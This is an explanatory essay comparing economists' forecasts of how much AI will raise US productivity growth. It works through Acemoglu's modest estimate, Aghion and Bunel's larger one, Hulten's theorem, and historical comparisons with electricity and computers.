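# Can AI Make Productivity Grow Much Faster, and Soon?

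## How AI savings, adoption and new ideas turn into economic growth

Productivity is the amount that an economy produces from a given amount of work and equipment. Over the long run, productivity growth is what makes a country richer. Economists' recent forecasts of how much artificial intelligence (AI), especially the language models that write text and computer code, will speed up that growth differ widely. Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates a gain of less than 1 percent in ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe an extreme scenario in which the gain reaches 13.4 percent in six years, or 2.10 points a year, about thirty times Acemoglu's annual figure.

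Both annual rates come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web tool that compares the inputs of the main forecasts. The centre belongs to Acemoglu's university. The extreme scenario comes from the Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic, which develops and sells AI. The institute's scenarios are presented as the writers' own views, with no probabilities attached, so the comparison is between a forecast and a hypothetical scenario. Still, both rates are calculated with nearly the same formula.

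### What the statistics measure

In a hypothetical economy the size of a small town, people work 200,000 hours a year and produce goods and services worth $10 million, so labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is $50. Workers receive 60 percent of the income as wages, and the owners of capital (machines, buildings, computers) receive the other 40 percent.

The next year everyone works the same hours, the stock of capital grows by 5 percent, and output grows by 3 percent, to $10.3 million. Labour productivity therefore also rises by 3 percent, to $51.50 an hour. Part of that rise comes from the extra capital. To estimate how much, economists weight each input by its share of income, on the reasoning that competing firms pay for a machine or an hour of work roughly what it adds to output. Capital has a weight of 40 percent, so 5 percent more of it explains 2 of the 3 percentage points.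 This growth in capital per worker is called capital deepening. The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, which means the town produces more from a given amount of labour and capital.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) does the same subtraction for the whole United States. In 2025 private business output outside farming grew by 2.6 percent and the combined inputs by 1.7 percent, which left 0.8 percent for TFP after rounding. Besides inventions, this remainder includes efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses, according to the notes to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's copy of the series. TFP growth therefore doesn't show the effect of AI separately.

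### From a cheaper task to a richer economy

Most forecasters of AI's effects treat the economy as a list of tasks. Korinek and colleagues give reviewing contracts and taking a patient's history as examples. In their model, adoption happens separately for each piece of work, so one law firm may review its contracts with AI while the firm next door does not. When someone uses AI for a task, it either helps a worker finish sooner or does the whole task. This difference matters a great deal for wages but, at least as a first approximation, not for TFP, because the TFP calculation includes only the fall in the cost of the work.

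Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, converts such savings into a figure for the whole economy. The TFP gain from a set of small improvements equals the cost saving on each task times that task's share of spending, added up over all tasks. Suppose an economy spends $100, of which $4 goes on bookkeeping, and AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 25 percent, to $3. The economy can now produce the same output for $99, and the dollar left over buys about 1 percent more of everything (0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01). A saving of just 1 percent on the other $96 would have had about the same effect.

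Applied to AI, the theorem gives the formula that the forecasters share:

TFP gain ≈ exposed share × adoption share × saving per task × labour share

The exposed share is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could do or speed up, weighted by the wages paid for each one. The adoption share is the share of that exposed work that people do with AI by a given date. The saving per task is how much AI lowers the cost of a task when someone uses it. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to wages. Because the exposed share counts only wages, multiplying it by the labour share converts it from a share of the wage bill into a share of all spending.

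Korinek and colleagues apply the formula to the middle of their three scenarios. In that scenario, by 2030 AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it on 40 percent of that work, it lowers costs by 0.45, and labour earns 60 percent of income. The product, 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.6, is 0.032, or a TFP gain of about 3 percent. The 0.45 is a logarithm, which economists like because successive savings can then be added together. It corresponds to a cost about 36 percent lower, or 57 percent more output for the same money. Forecasters quote savings in all of these forms, and confusing them can inflate a forecast by half even when forecasters agree on the saving itself.

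Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate differences compound. No single input differs by more than threefold between Acemoglu's forecast and the extreme scenario, yet the products differ more than twentyfold. Acemoglu's gain also takes ten years to arrive, compared with six in the extreme scenario, which widens the gap in annual rates to thirtyfold. The inputs also do not match perfectly. The MIT Stone Center points out that Acemoglu's second input is the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate, while Korinek and colleagues use the share of the work that AI performs.

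### Why the formula holds only for small changes

Hulten's theorem uses spending shares from before the improvement, but large savings change those shares. Suppose bookkeeping takes $50 of every $100 spent, and the economy always needs bookkeeping and everything else in the same proportions. If AI halves the cost of bookkeeping, it saves $25, a quarter of all spending, as the theorem predicts. If AI halves the cost again, the old shares imply that it should save another quarter. But bookkeeping now takes only $25 of every $75, so the second halving saves $12.50, a sixth of spending. A third halving would save a tenth.

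How fast the weight shrinks depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the economy replaces one thing with another. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models, explains it as the percentage by which buyers raise the relative quantity they purchase when a good's relative price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is below one, buyers do not raise their purchases enough to make up for the lower price, and the good's share of spending shrinks. The survey gives the example of food, which took a larger share of people's incomes when it was scarce. If the elasticity is above one, the good's share of spending grows, as it did when factory goods became plentiful and could replace handmade ones. In that case the formula understates a large gain.

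Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so in their model more of one task can't easily make up for less of another. As AI makes some tasks cheaper, the tasks it has not improved take up a growing share of spending and become bottlenecks that limit total output.

For effects of the size in dispute, though, the formula's error is small. In the middle scenario, the exact solution is 0.029 and the formula gives 0.032. In the extreme one, the MIT Stone Center gets 14.4 percent from the formula and 13.4 percent from the full model. A lower elasticity would widen the gap, but on these numbers the forecasts differ far more because of their inputs than because of whether they use the formula or an exact calculation.

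Forecasts differ much more when one forecaster quotes TFP and another quotes GDP, the total output of the economy. In the same middle scenario, TFP in 2030 is about 3 percent higher than it would be without AI, and GDP is 8.3 percent higher. Capital deepening accounts for the difference. AI that takes over work needs computers to run on, so the return on capital rises and investors supply more of it. Korinek and colleagues' numbers imply a capital stock about 14 percent larger than it would be without AI. Weighted by capital's 40 percent share of income, that adds about 5 percentage points to the 3 from TFP.

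Capital deepening cannot sustain growth forever on its own. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below one. If those estimates are right and nothing else improves, each additional machine per worker adds less output than the one before, and growth in output per person eventually stops.

### The second route: new ideas

The formula gives the total gain up to some date, so AI adds to growth only while one of the inputs is still rising. The exposed share and the adoption share cannot go above 100 percent. The saving per task can keep growing, but with an elasticity below one it applies to a shrinking share of spending. Acemoglu notes that his version of Hulten's theorem applies so long as AI works through cost savings and productivity improvements in individual tasks. The formula leaves out any gains from AI helping people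 discover new methods, materials and products.

Economists describe discovery with an ideas production function, an equation for how much new knowledge a given research effort yields. Korinek and colleagues use a standard one, which in its simplest form reads:

new ideas per year = constant × research effort × (stock of ideas)^φ

The exponent φ (phi) determines how much past discoveries help researchers make new ones. If φ equals one, a constant research effort makes the stock of ideas grow by the same percentage every year, however large the stock already is, and doubling the effort permanently doubles the growth rate. If φ is below one, as Korinek and colleagues assume based on earlier research, each additional 1% increase in the stock takes more effort than the last, which economists call fishing out.

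In that second case, suppose AI doubles research effort overnight, and effort then grows only as fast as it did before. Discovery at first runs at twice its old speed. But as the stock of ideas rises above its former path, further progress gets harder, and the growth rate falls back to where it started. With the value that Korinek and colleagues adopt, the stock of ideas over decades becomes about 27 percent larger than it would have been without the doubling.

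Their own scenarios give research a much smaller boost than a doubling. They assume AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so it helps research only by making the economy bigger. If GDP is 5 percent higher because of AI, TFP growth rises from 1.00 to about 1.05 percent a year. The effect is close to zero largely because new ideas do not improve AI in their model, and they say their estimate of this channel is probably a lower bound. If better AI did better research, which in turn produced better AI, research effort would rise with the stock of ideas, and the growth rate need not fall back at all.

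### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output. It may take years to arrive, but the economy then grows at its old rate from a higher base. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. The two can look almost identical over ten years. The table shows an economy that starts at 100 and would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. On the first AI path, AI raises output evenly over ten years until it is 10 percent higher than it would have been, and the gain then stays at 10 percent. On the second, growth rises from 2 to 3 percent a year and stays there.

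| Year | No AI | One-time gain of 10 percent | Growth of 3 percent for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110.4 | 115.8 | 115.9 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 134.1 | 134.4 |
| 20 | 148.6 | 163.5 | 180.6 |

The two AI paths are indistinguishable in year ten, but by year twenty the gap between them is larger than the entire one-time gain. A forecast of one extra point a year for a decade therefore leaves open the more important question of whether faster growth continues afterward. For this reason, the MIT Stone Center warns that its annual rates do not apply beyond the period of each forecast.

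Explosive growth goes further than a steady growth effect because the growth rate itself keeps rising. Some of the models that Trammell and Korinek survey even produce infinite output in finite time. They point out that physics rules this out, but they take seriously a path that resembles explosive growth until a limited resource, such as land or energy, constrains it.

### What would count as large, and as fast

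In the United States, output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). At that rate it doubles in about 32 years. From the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 it grew by 1.5 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes about 47 years. Growth has varied over long periods, and the Bureau's *Contributions to labor productivity growth* splits it into its parts, with data up to 2018. The skills column covers changes in the make-up of the workforce, and the parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

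| Period | Labour productivity, percent a year | From TFP | From more capital per hour | From skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The natural comparison for AI is the boom that began in the late 1990s, when firms bought computers and connected them to the internet. Gordon and Sayed (2024), who date the boom from 1996 to 2004, also put labour productivity growth at 3.3 percent a year. Labour productivity grew 1.6 points a year faster during the boom than in 1981–97, and TFP accounted for 1.0 of those points. Computers may not have produced all of that gain. Even so, the extreme scenario's 2.10 points a year would be about twice the boom's extra TFP growth, and the middle scenario's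 0.51 points would be about half of it.

Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to see in official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes growth rates to one decimal place, and its routine revision in autumn 2026 changed the 2024 figure by 0.2 points.

The boom ended, and after 2005 labour productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year, more slowly than before computers took off. Gordon and Sayed calculate that it grew more slowly in the 2010s than in any other decade on record, at 1.1 percent a year in the private business sector. Computers therefore seem to have brought a one-time rise in the level of productivity, which took most of a decade to arrive, rather than permanently faster growth.

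The table contains no precedent for transformative growth, meaning growth several times faster than the roughly 2 percent a year that is normal in rich countries. US GDP, which rises with hours worked as well as productivity, has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* At that rate it doubles roughly every 23 years, while at the 15 percent a year that the extreme scenario reaches by 2030, it would double in five.

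## The case for modest gains

Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, wrote his paper in response to forecasts far less dramatic than the extreme scenario. The bank Goldman Sachs, for example, had predicted in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. He argues that forecasters should apply Hulten's theorem to task shares and savings that researchers have measured. When he does this himself, the total is small:

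TFP gain over ten years ≈ 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.66 percent over ten years. He assumes that AI could do or speed up 20 percent of the economy's tasks, and that within ten years firms will find it worth using on 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. On these tasks, AI cuts labour costs by 27 percent. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of total costs, so the total cost of these tasks falls by 14.4 percent. Multiplying that by their 4.6 percent share gives 0.66 percent. He warns that nobody can estimate these inputs accurately, but he thinks 0.66 percent is probably an upper limit.

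### Where the four inputs come from

The exposed share comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Eloundou and colleagues rated how much of people's work language models could do or speed up. They started from the roughly 19,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Human annotators and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, both rated the tasks. Acemoglu uses GPT-4's ratings, which estimate how much of each task AI could take over, in steps of 25 percent. These ratings allow for software that developers might later build on top of language models, so they go beyond what the models of 2023 could do alone. Acemoglu counts a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it, weights each occupation by its total pay, and gets 20 percent.

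These ratings contain no dates and no information about whether using AI would pay. For that he relies on a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, picked out 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products for defects. They surveyed people who knew the work about how accurate a system would need to be to replace a human, estimated what it would cost to build and run one, and compared that with the wages it would save over five years. (The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab paid for the study.)

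Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes up about 6 percent of a baker's work, so a camera system that did it would save roughly $14,000 a year. In the study's standard case, a system costs about $1.8 million to build and $240,000 a year to maintain, so the bakery is better off having its bakers do the checking. Large firms can spread the cost over more workers. Across US businesses outside farming, the study found that automation would be cost-effective for visual tasks that account for 23 percent of the wages paid for such work.

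Acemoglu gets the 27 percent saving by averaging the results of two studies from 2023. Noy and Zhang gave white-collar workers short writing tasks, such as press releases, and those allowed to use ChatGPT-3.5 finished about 40 percent faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a customer service company as it introduced an AI assistant, and found that agents who had it resolved problems about 14 percent faster. The most productive fifth of agents did not get faster.

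He leaves a third experiment out of his main estimate. In it, Peng and colleagues asked freelance programmers to write a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8 percent faster. He considers this task too narrow, and too well suited to Copilot's training, to be a good guide to other work. Including the experiment would raise the average saving to 36 percent and the TFP gain to 0.89 percent.

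The labour share is the least controversial input. He takes each industry's labour share from the US national accounts and gives more weight to industries with more work exposed to AI.

### Easy and hard tasks

All three experiments tested AI on work that suited it, and Acemoglu expects much of the remaining work to suit it less. He calls a task easy to learn if there is a reliable measure of success and a simple link between actions and success. Boiling an egg and writing a standard piece of code are both easy in this sense, because anyone can check whether the egg is done or the code runs. Some tasks that are hard for people also count as easy. In chess, for example, a program can check whether it has won, and AI has found strong moves that human experts had not considered.

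Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard for AI to learn. The cause may depend on many past events in the patient's life, many rare conditions are possible, and AI has no large collection of correct diagnoses and successful treatments to learn from. It can still learn by imitating doctors, but without a clear measure of success, its developers can't easily tell which doctors are best to imitate. He therefore expects AI to perform about as well as the average doctor, which limits how much it can save.

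To estimate how much exposed work is hard, he and a research assistant classified part of it by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. By pay, 72.6 percent came out as easy. He had no measurements of savings on hard tasks, so he assumed 7 percent of labour costs, half the saving in the customer service experiment. Easy tasks then contribute 3.3 percent of the economy times a total saving of 14.4 percent, and hard tasks contribute 1.3 percent times 3.7 percent. Together they raise TFP by 0.53 percent in ten years, a figure he finds more reasonable than 0.66. (An earlier draft gave 0.55 and 0.71 percent, and some replies to him use those numbers.)

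The forecast depends very little on the 7 percent, though. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the gain would still be 0.48 percent. The distinction would matter much more if AI spread well beyond the 4.6 percent of tasks he expects it to affect.

### From TFP to GDP and welfare

Capital deepening makes the GDP gain larger than the TFP gain. If the capital stock grows as fast as output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. Acemoglu puts that share at 57 percent here, which gives a GDP gain of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over ten years. In a fuller model, where firms also invest in order to automate, the gain is 1.4 to 1.56 percent. He doesn't think this additional investment makes people better off, since they pay for it by consuming less.

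GDP can also rise while people become worse off. He expects some of the new tasks that AI creates to be harmful, such as producing deepfakes, running manipulative advertising or attacking computer systems, and GDP counts spending on these as a gain. He roughly estimates the harm using a social media experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023). On average, the college students in the experiment would pay $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others were using it, but would also pay $19 a month to get everyone in their network off it. From this he estimates that users lose 36 cents for each dollar a platform earns.

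He estimates that social media, digital advertising, IT security and cyberattacks together come to about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI created harmful activity on the same scale, GDP would rise by 2 percent while people lost the equivalent of 0.72 percent (0.02 × 0.36), more than the entire 0.66 percent TFP gain. He calls the calculation very speculative, and it is, because the 2 percent is the size of existing industries, and much of their revenue has nothing to do with manipulation. In a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the writer also questions the comparison with social media, since people seem to use AI image generators because they enjoy them, not because their friends are there. The main forecast doesn't include this harm, so rejecting the calculation leaves it unchanged.

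### Is 23 percent too low?

The 23 percent figure is the weakest input. Acemoglu uses it for a ten-year forecast, but Svanberg and colleagues based it on costs at the time. They simulated later years separately, and the results depend heavily on how fast costs fall. If systems get 50 percent cheaper every year, half of visual work is worth automating by 2026, but if they get only 10 percent cheaper every year, less than half is worth automating even by 2042. Acemoglu also considers a case in which falling costs raise the share to 30 percent, which gives a TFP gain of about 0.9 percent. He doubts that costs will fall much faster than that, because cheaper computer chips don't lower the cost of data and programming.

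He also applies a figure from computer vision to all of AI, mostly because he had no other source, and admits that this is "not an innocuous step". The 23 percent is low because each firm in the study has to build its own system. When Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share rose to 49 percent. When they assumed that one system could serve the whole economy, it rose to 88 percent. They thought such a system was unlikely for vision any time soon, because one that finds broken bones in X-rays may not be able to find cancer in ultrasounds, and because many firms would not want to share their data.

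Language models are much closer to the shared case, because thousands of firms can pay for access to the same model without any of them spending $1.8 million to build it. Svanberg and colleagues note that language skills carry over between settings better than visual ones, and that firms often already have plenty of text for adapting a model. They still expected many uses to require adaptation to a firm's own products and documents, and left measuring how many to later research. So 23 percent is probably too low for language models, but their study can't show by how much.

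The 23 percent and the 27 percent also describe different uses of AI. The 23 percent comes from the vision study, which looks at replacing a person on a task with an equally accurate system. The 27 percent comes from experiments in which people worked faster with an AI assistant. An assistant doesn't have to match a person's accuracy, so it should be worth using on far more than 23 percent of exposed work. A system that replaces a person saves the whole labour cost of the task, minus the cost of the system. By combining the low share from replacement with the low saving from assistance, Acemoglu makes the total smaller than either use might justify. His partial defence is that industrial robots replace people but save only about 30 percent of labour costs, according to expert reports.

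Newer research on vision does not clearly support a higher figure. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, uses a model in which firms can choose to automate just part of a task. Each further improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, so firms often stop partway and leave the rest to people. When each firm builds its own system, only about 11 percent of visual work, measured by pay, is worth automating. That figure rises sharply when firms can share systems, as it did in the earlier study. Li and colleagues expect it to be considerably higher once they include language models, partly because such models can do more kinds of work, but they give no estimate. Their results support a low figure only to the extent that adapting a language model to a particular job costs as much as building a vision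 system.

### Are the savings out of date?

The experiments behind the 27 percent used tools that are very old by 2026 standards. Noy and Zhang's participants had ChatGPT-3.5, and Copilot at the time ran on a version of GPT-3. Better models could save more time on the same tasks and help with tasks that the old ones couldn't do. Acemoglu also ignores changes in quality, although graders in the writing experiment scored the work done with ChatGPT 18 percent higher. An average of two such different results is also unreliable. The customer service figure alone would give a TFP gain of 0.34 percent, and the writing figure alone would give 0.98 percent.

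Other problems with the experiments make 27 percent look too high. They covered short or routine tasks that suited AI, and they measured the time workers saved, which a firm may struggle to turn into lower costs. Firms usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and Acemoglu cites research suggesting that this slow early phase lasted at least 20 years for digital technologies. He also notes that fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and that small and medium-sized firms, which do much of the exposed work, tend to be slow to adopt it. He didn't adjust his estimate for these delays, which is one reason he calls it an upper limit.

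The table shows how much the result changes with other inputs. Everything not mentioned in a row stays as in the published estimate.

| Inputs | Where the change comes from | TFP gain over ten years, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | Acemoglu | 0.66 |
| Smaller saving on hard tasks | Acemoglu | 0.53 |
| Labour saving of 36 percent | Acemoglu, with the programming experiment | 0.89 |
| AI worth using on 49 percent of exposed work | Svanberg and colleagues, very cheap systems | 1.4 |
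| AI worth using on 88 percent of exposed work | Svanberg and colleagues, one system for the whole economy | 2.5 |
| 88 percent, and a labour saving of 54 percent | As above, with double the measured saving for illustration | 5.1 |

With generous values for both disputed inputs, the gain is about eight times the published 0.66 percent. It comes to roughly 0.5 points a year, the same as in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario. That would be a substantial improvement on recent growth, but it is far from transformative, and a transformative gain is hard to get from this formula as long as only 20 percent of tasks are exposed.

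That 20 percent depends on Acemoglu's cutoff, which counts a task as zero if AI could do exactly half of it. Svanberg and colleagues cite a broader estimate from the same exposure research, that language models could at least partly automate about 50 percent of tasks. Using 50 percent in the last row of the table would raise the gain to about 13 percent, although AI would surely save less on tasks where it can do only a small part of the work.

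His public estimate has stayed close to his original one. In a spring 2025 interview with MIT Technology Review, quoted in Greenspun's blog post *A Nobel laureate on the economics of artificial intelligence* (2025), he said AI would affect office work such as summarising data and recognising patterns. He put this at "about 5% of the economy", close to the 4.6 percent in the paper, and expected there still to be journalists, financial analysts and HR staff. Greenspun objects that AI may also include self-driving vehicles, and that drivers held about 3 percent of US jobs in 2016. The ratings behind the 20 percent concern language models, image recognition and the software around them, so they probably miss most driving work.

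### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu names several ways in which AI could raise productivity besides savings on existing work, and he excludes them from his estimate.

One is improving work that machines already do. His examples include IT security, inventory control and quality control. He leaves these gains out because, he says, generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) affects different tasks from those that earlier technologies automated. That argument is reasonable for chatbots, but he also says his numbers apply to all of AI, and other kinds of AI can improve automated systems directly, for instance by catching more fraudulent card payments.

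He also excludes new products and new kinds of work, though he accepts that they could add more to productivity than all the savings on existing tasks, as they did with electricity and the internet. He gives three reasons. The gains are hard to measure, and the exposure studies don't cover them. He thinks AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, so useful new tasks will appear slowly. He also thinks the best uses may require new institutions and regulations.

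The Marginal Revolution writer rejects this reasoning and says the gains look small because the paper assumes AI will not do anything new. A product that did not exist before was in effect infinitely expensive, so its arrival can be worth far more than a small cost saving on an old one. He adds that the paper also leaves out the productivity AI could add by driving the least efficient firms out of business, as international trade does. These are good objections to calling 0.66 percent an upper limit on AI's total effect. The reply does not estimate the size of the missing gains, but the difficulty of measuring them is no reason to think they are small.

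Finally, Acemoglu's forecast excludes scientific research. He notes that AI has already helped predict how proteins fold and find new crystal structures, but he thinks large-scale advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years. The Marginal Revolution writer asks where science ends and ordinary productivity begins, and whether better software engineering counts as science. He adds that if large gains came in years 10 to 15, the forecast could be correct but misleading about AI's effect on the economy.

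Acemoglu believes much bigger gains are possible. He would like developers to build tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information about the problem they are working on, and to put less effort into systems that hold human-like conversations. He doesn't expect this to happen without a fundamental change in the industry's direction. His low forecast is therefore partly a prediction about what AI companies will choose to build, and the experiments and cost studies he relies on contain little evidence about that.

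## The case for a large but limited gain

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain ten times as large:

TFP gain over ten years ≈ 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France and Simon Bunel of the French central bank estimate that AI could add 0.68 points a year to productivity growth, or 6.8 percent over ten years. They are among the economists who expect AI to do for productivity roughly what electricity and computers did. A gain of that size would be easy to see in the statistics, but it would stop growing once firms had finished adopting the technology.

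### Why their inputs are higher

Aghion and Bunel compare several studies' estimates of the exposed share. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings gave about 20 percent, and a similar study by the International Labour Organization gave 18.5 percent for rich countries. Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks, and got 60 percent for the United States and 68 percent for the United Kingdom. Aghion and Bunel use 60 percent without explaining why they prefer that study. Such a broad measure probably includes a lot of work where AI helps only a little, and firms are unlikely to save 40 percent on that work.

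They think the 23 percent adoption share is too low because it holds costs at their current level and covers only computer vision, where AI has improved more slowly than in speech or handwriting. They instead use the scenario in Svanberg and colleagues' simulations in which systems get 22 percent cheaper every year, which is how fast the price of computing had been falling, according to a 2022 estimate. In that scenario, about half of exposed tasks are worth automating within ten years. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80 percent, but they doubt that costs will fall as fast as computing power grows.

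Half is a reasonable guess for language models, because firms can use them without building their own. But the price of computing is a weak argument for that guess, since computing is only part of a system's cost.

Aghion and Bunel estimate the saving per task from the same experiments that Acemoglu discusses. They note that the customer service gain grew from 14 percent in the first month to about 25 percent after three months, so they use the later figure. That alone would raise Acemoglu's average from 27 to 32.5 percent. They also include the programming experiment that he left out, at 55.8 percent, which brings the average to 40 percent.

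The labour share of 57 percent comes from an early draft of Acemoglu's paper. He later published 53.5 percent, so this small difference isn't a real disagreement.

Aghion and Bunel also give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, which they get by setting every input to its lowest or highest value. The 0.68 they call their median estimate is near the middle of that range, but it assumes an exposed share of 60 percent, close to the top of their range for that input, and a saving of 40 percent, the largest they consider. Using the midpoint of each input's range would give a gain of about 4.3 percent over ten years, instead of 6.8.

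### Where the tenfold gap comes from

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, the effect of changing one depends on the others. Raising the exposed share from 20 to 60 percent adds only 1.3 points to Acemoglu's gain of 0.66 percent. Lowering it from 60 to 20 percent cuts Aghion and Bunel's gain of 6.8 percent by 4.6 points.

Logarithms avoid this problem. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so each input accounts for a fixed share of the gap, whichever one changes first. The ratios below come from the inputs that the MIT Stone Center compares.

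| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of gap, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.00 | 1.099 | 47 |
| Adoption share | 23% | 50% | 2.17 | 0.777 | 33 |
| Saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.48 | 0.393 | 17 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.063 | 3 |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 2.332 | 100 |

The exposed share, for example, accounts for 1.099/2.332, or 47 percent, of the gap. About 80 percent of the gap comes from how much of the economy's work people will do with AI, and only 17 percent from how much they will save by using it.

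### What counts as exposed

Part of the difference in exposure may come from how Acemoglu read a scale. Arnon (2025) makes this argument in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to half, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all. For convenience, they also scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

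Acemoglu treated the scores as percentages, so he took 0.5 to mean that AI could do exactly half of a task. He counted only tasks where it could do more than half, which left out the middle group. By the original definition, AI could do 50 to 90 percent of each task in that group. Arnon includes these tasks at 70 percent, the midpoint, and finds that 40 percent of US labour income is exposed, twice Acemoglu's figure. If he used the original scores directly as weights, he would get 38 percent.

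If we replace 20 percent with 40 percent in Acemoglu's formula and change nothing else, it gives a gain of about 1.3 percent over ten years. On a log scale, that closes about 30 percent of the gap between his estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. Arnon's correction looks right on the definitions he cites, but the saving on the middle group may be smaller, because people would still have to do up to half of each task.

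Arnon's own forecast is much closer to Acemoglu's than to Aghion and Bunel's, because he keeps the assumption that firms will eventually automate only 23 percent of exposed tasks. At current shares, those tasks make up just under 10 percent of GDP. He expects this to grow to about 15 percent over two decades, as exposed industries expand and more tasks become worth automating. He also expects the saving in labour costs to grow from 25 to 40 percent.

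Arnon bases his timetable on how fast personal computers, the internet and cloud computing spread. He projects that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032, after which the boost fades. TFP and GDP would each be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than without AI, and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. A permanent boost to growth of slightly less than 0.04 points would remain, because the industries that gain most from AI would grow faster than others even without it and become a larger part of the economy. He leaves out changes in quality, new products and any effect on innovation.

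### Electricity and computers as a guide

Aghion and Bunel's second method uses two earlier technological booms instead of the formula. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 and, after factories had adopted electricity, by 3.1 percent a year in 1921–32, a rise of 1.3 points. In the United States, it grew by 1.4 percent a year in 1984–95 and 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, a rise of 0.8 points from computers and the internet. If AI has a similar effect, it will raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points for about a decade.

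Electricity took about thirty years to have this effect. Early factories ran all their machines from one long rotating shaft, as water-powered mills had, so managers had to place similar machines next to each other. Once small electric motors could power each machine separately, factories could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which made the assembly line possible. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to need similar reorganisation. They count about thirty years from the 1990s, when researchers moved from hand-written rules to systems that learn from data, and conclude that the gains should arrive within a few years.

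The starting date is doubtful. Few firms could do much with the machine learning of the 1990s, and if the thirty years began with ChatGPT in 2022, the boom would come in the 2050s. The size of the boost is also uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for the computer boom imply that annual productivity growth rose by 1.6 percentage points, twice Aghion and Bunel's 0.8, partly because Aghion and Bunel's boom period includes the slower years up to 2007. Other factors also affected growth in both periods, and two booms are a small sample.

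They also give a reason why AI could raise productivity growth less than computers did. One explanation they cite for the slowdown after 2005 is that a few very large technology firms came to dominate industries and discouraged new firms from entering. Such firms took years to become dominant during the computer boom, but they already control much of the data and computing power that AI requires. Aghion and Bunel don't lower their estimate to account for this.

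### How Goldman Sachs got 1.5 points

Economists at Goldman Sachs also looked at electric motors and personal computers, but they estimated the effect of AI separately and found that it was about the same. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) judged that AI could do 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in O*NET, including processing information and scheduling. They assumed that AI could handle tasks up to difficulty 4 on a 7-point scale, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building, but not tasks at difficulty 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital. They also excluded jobs in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of US work.

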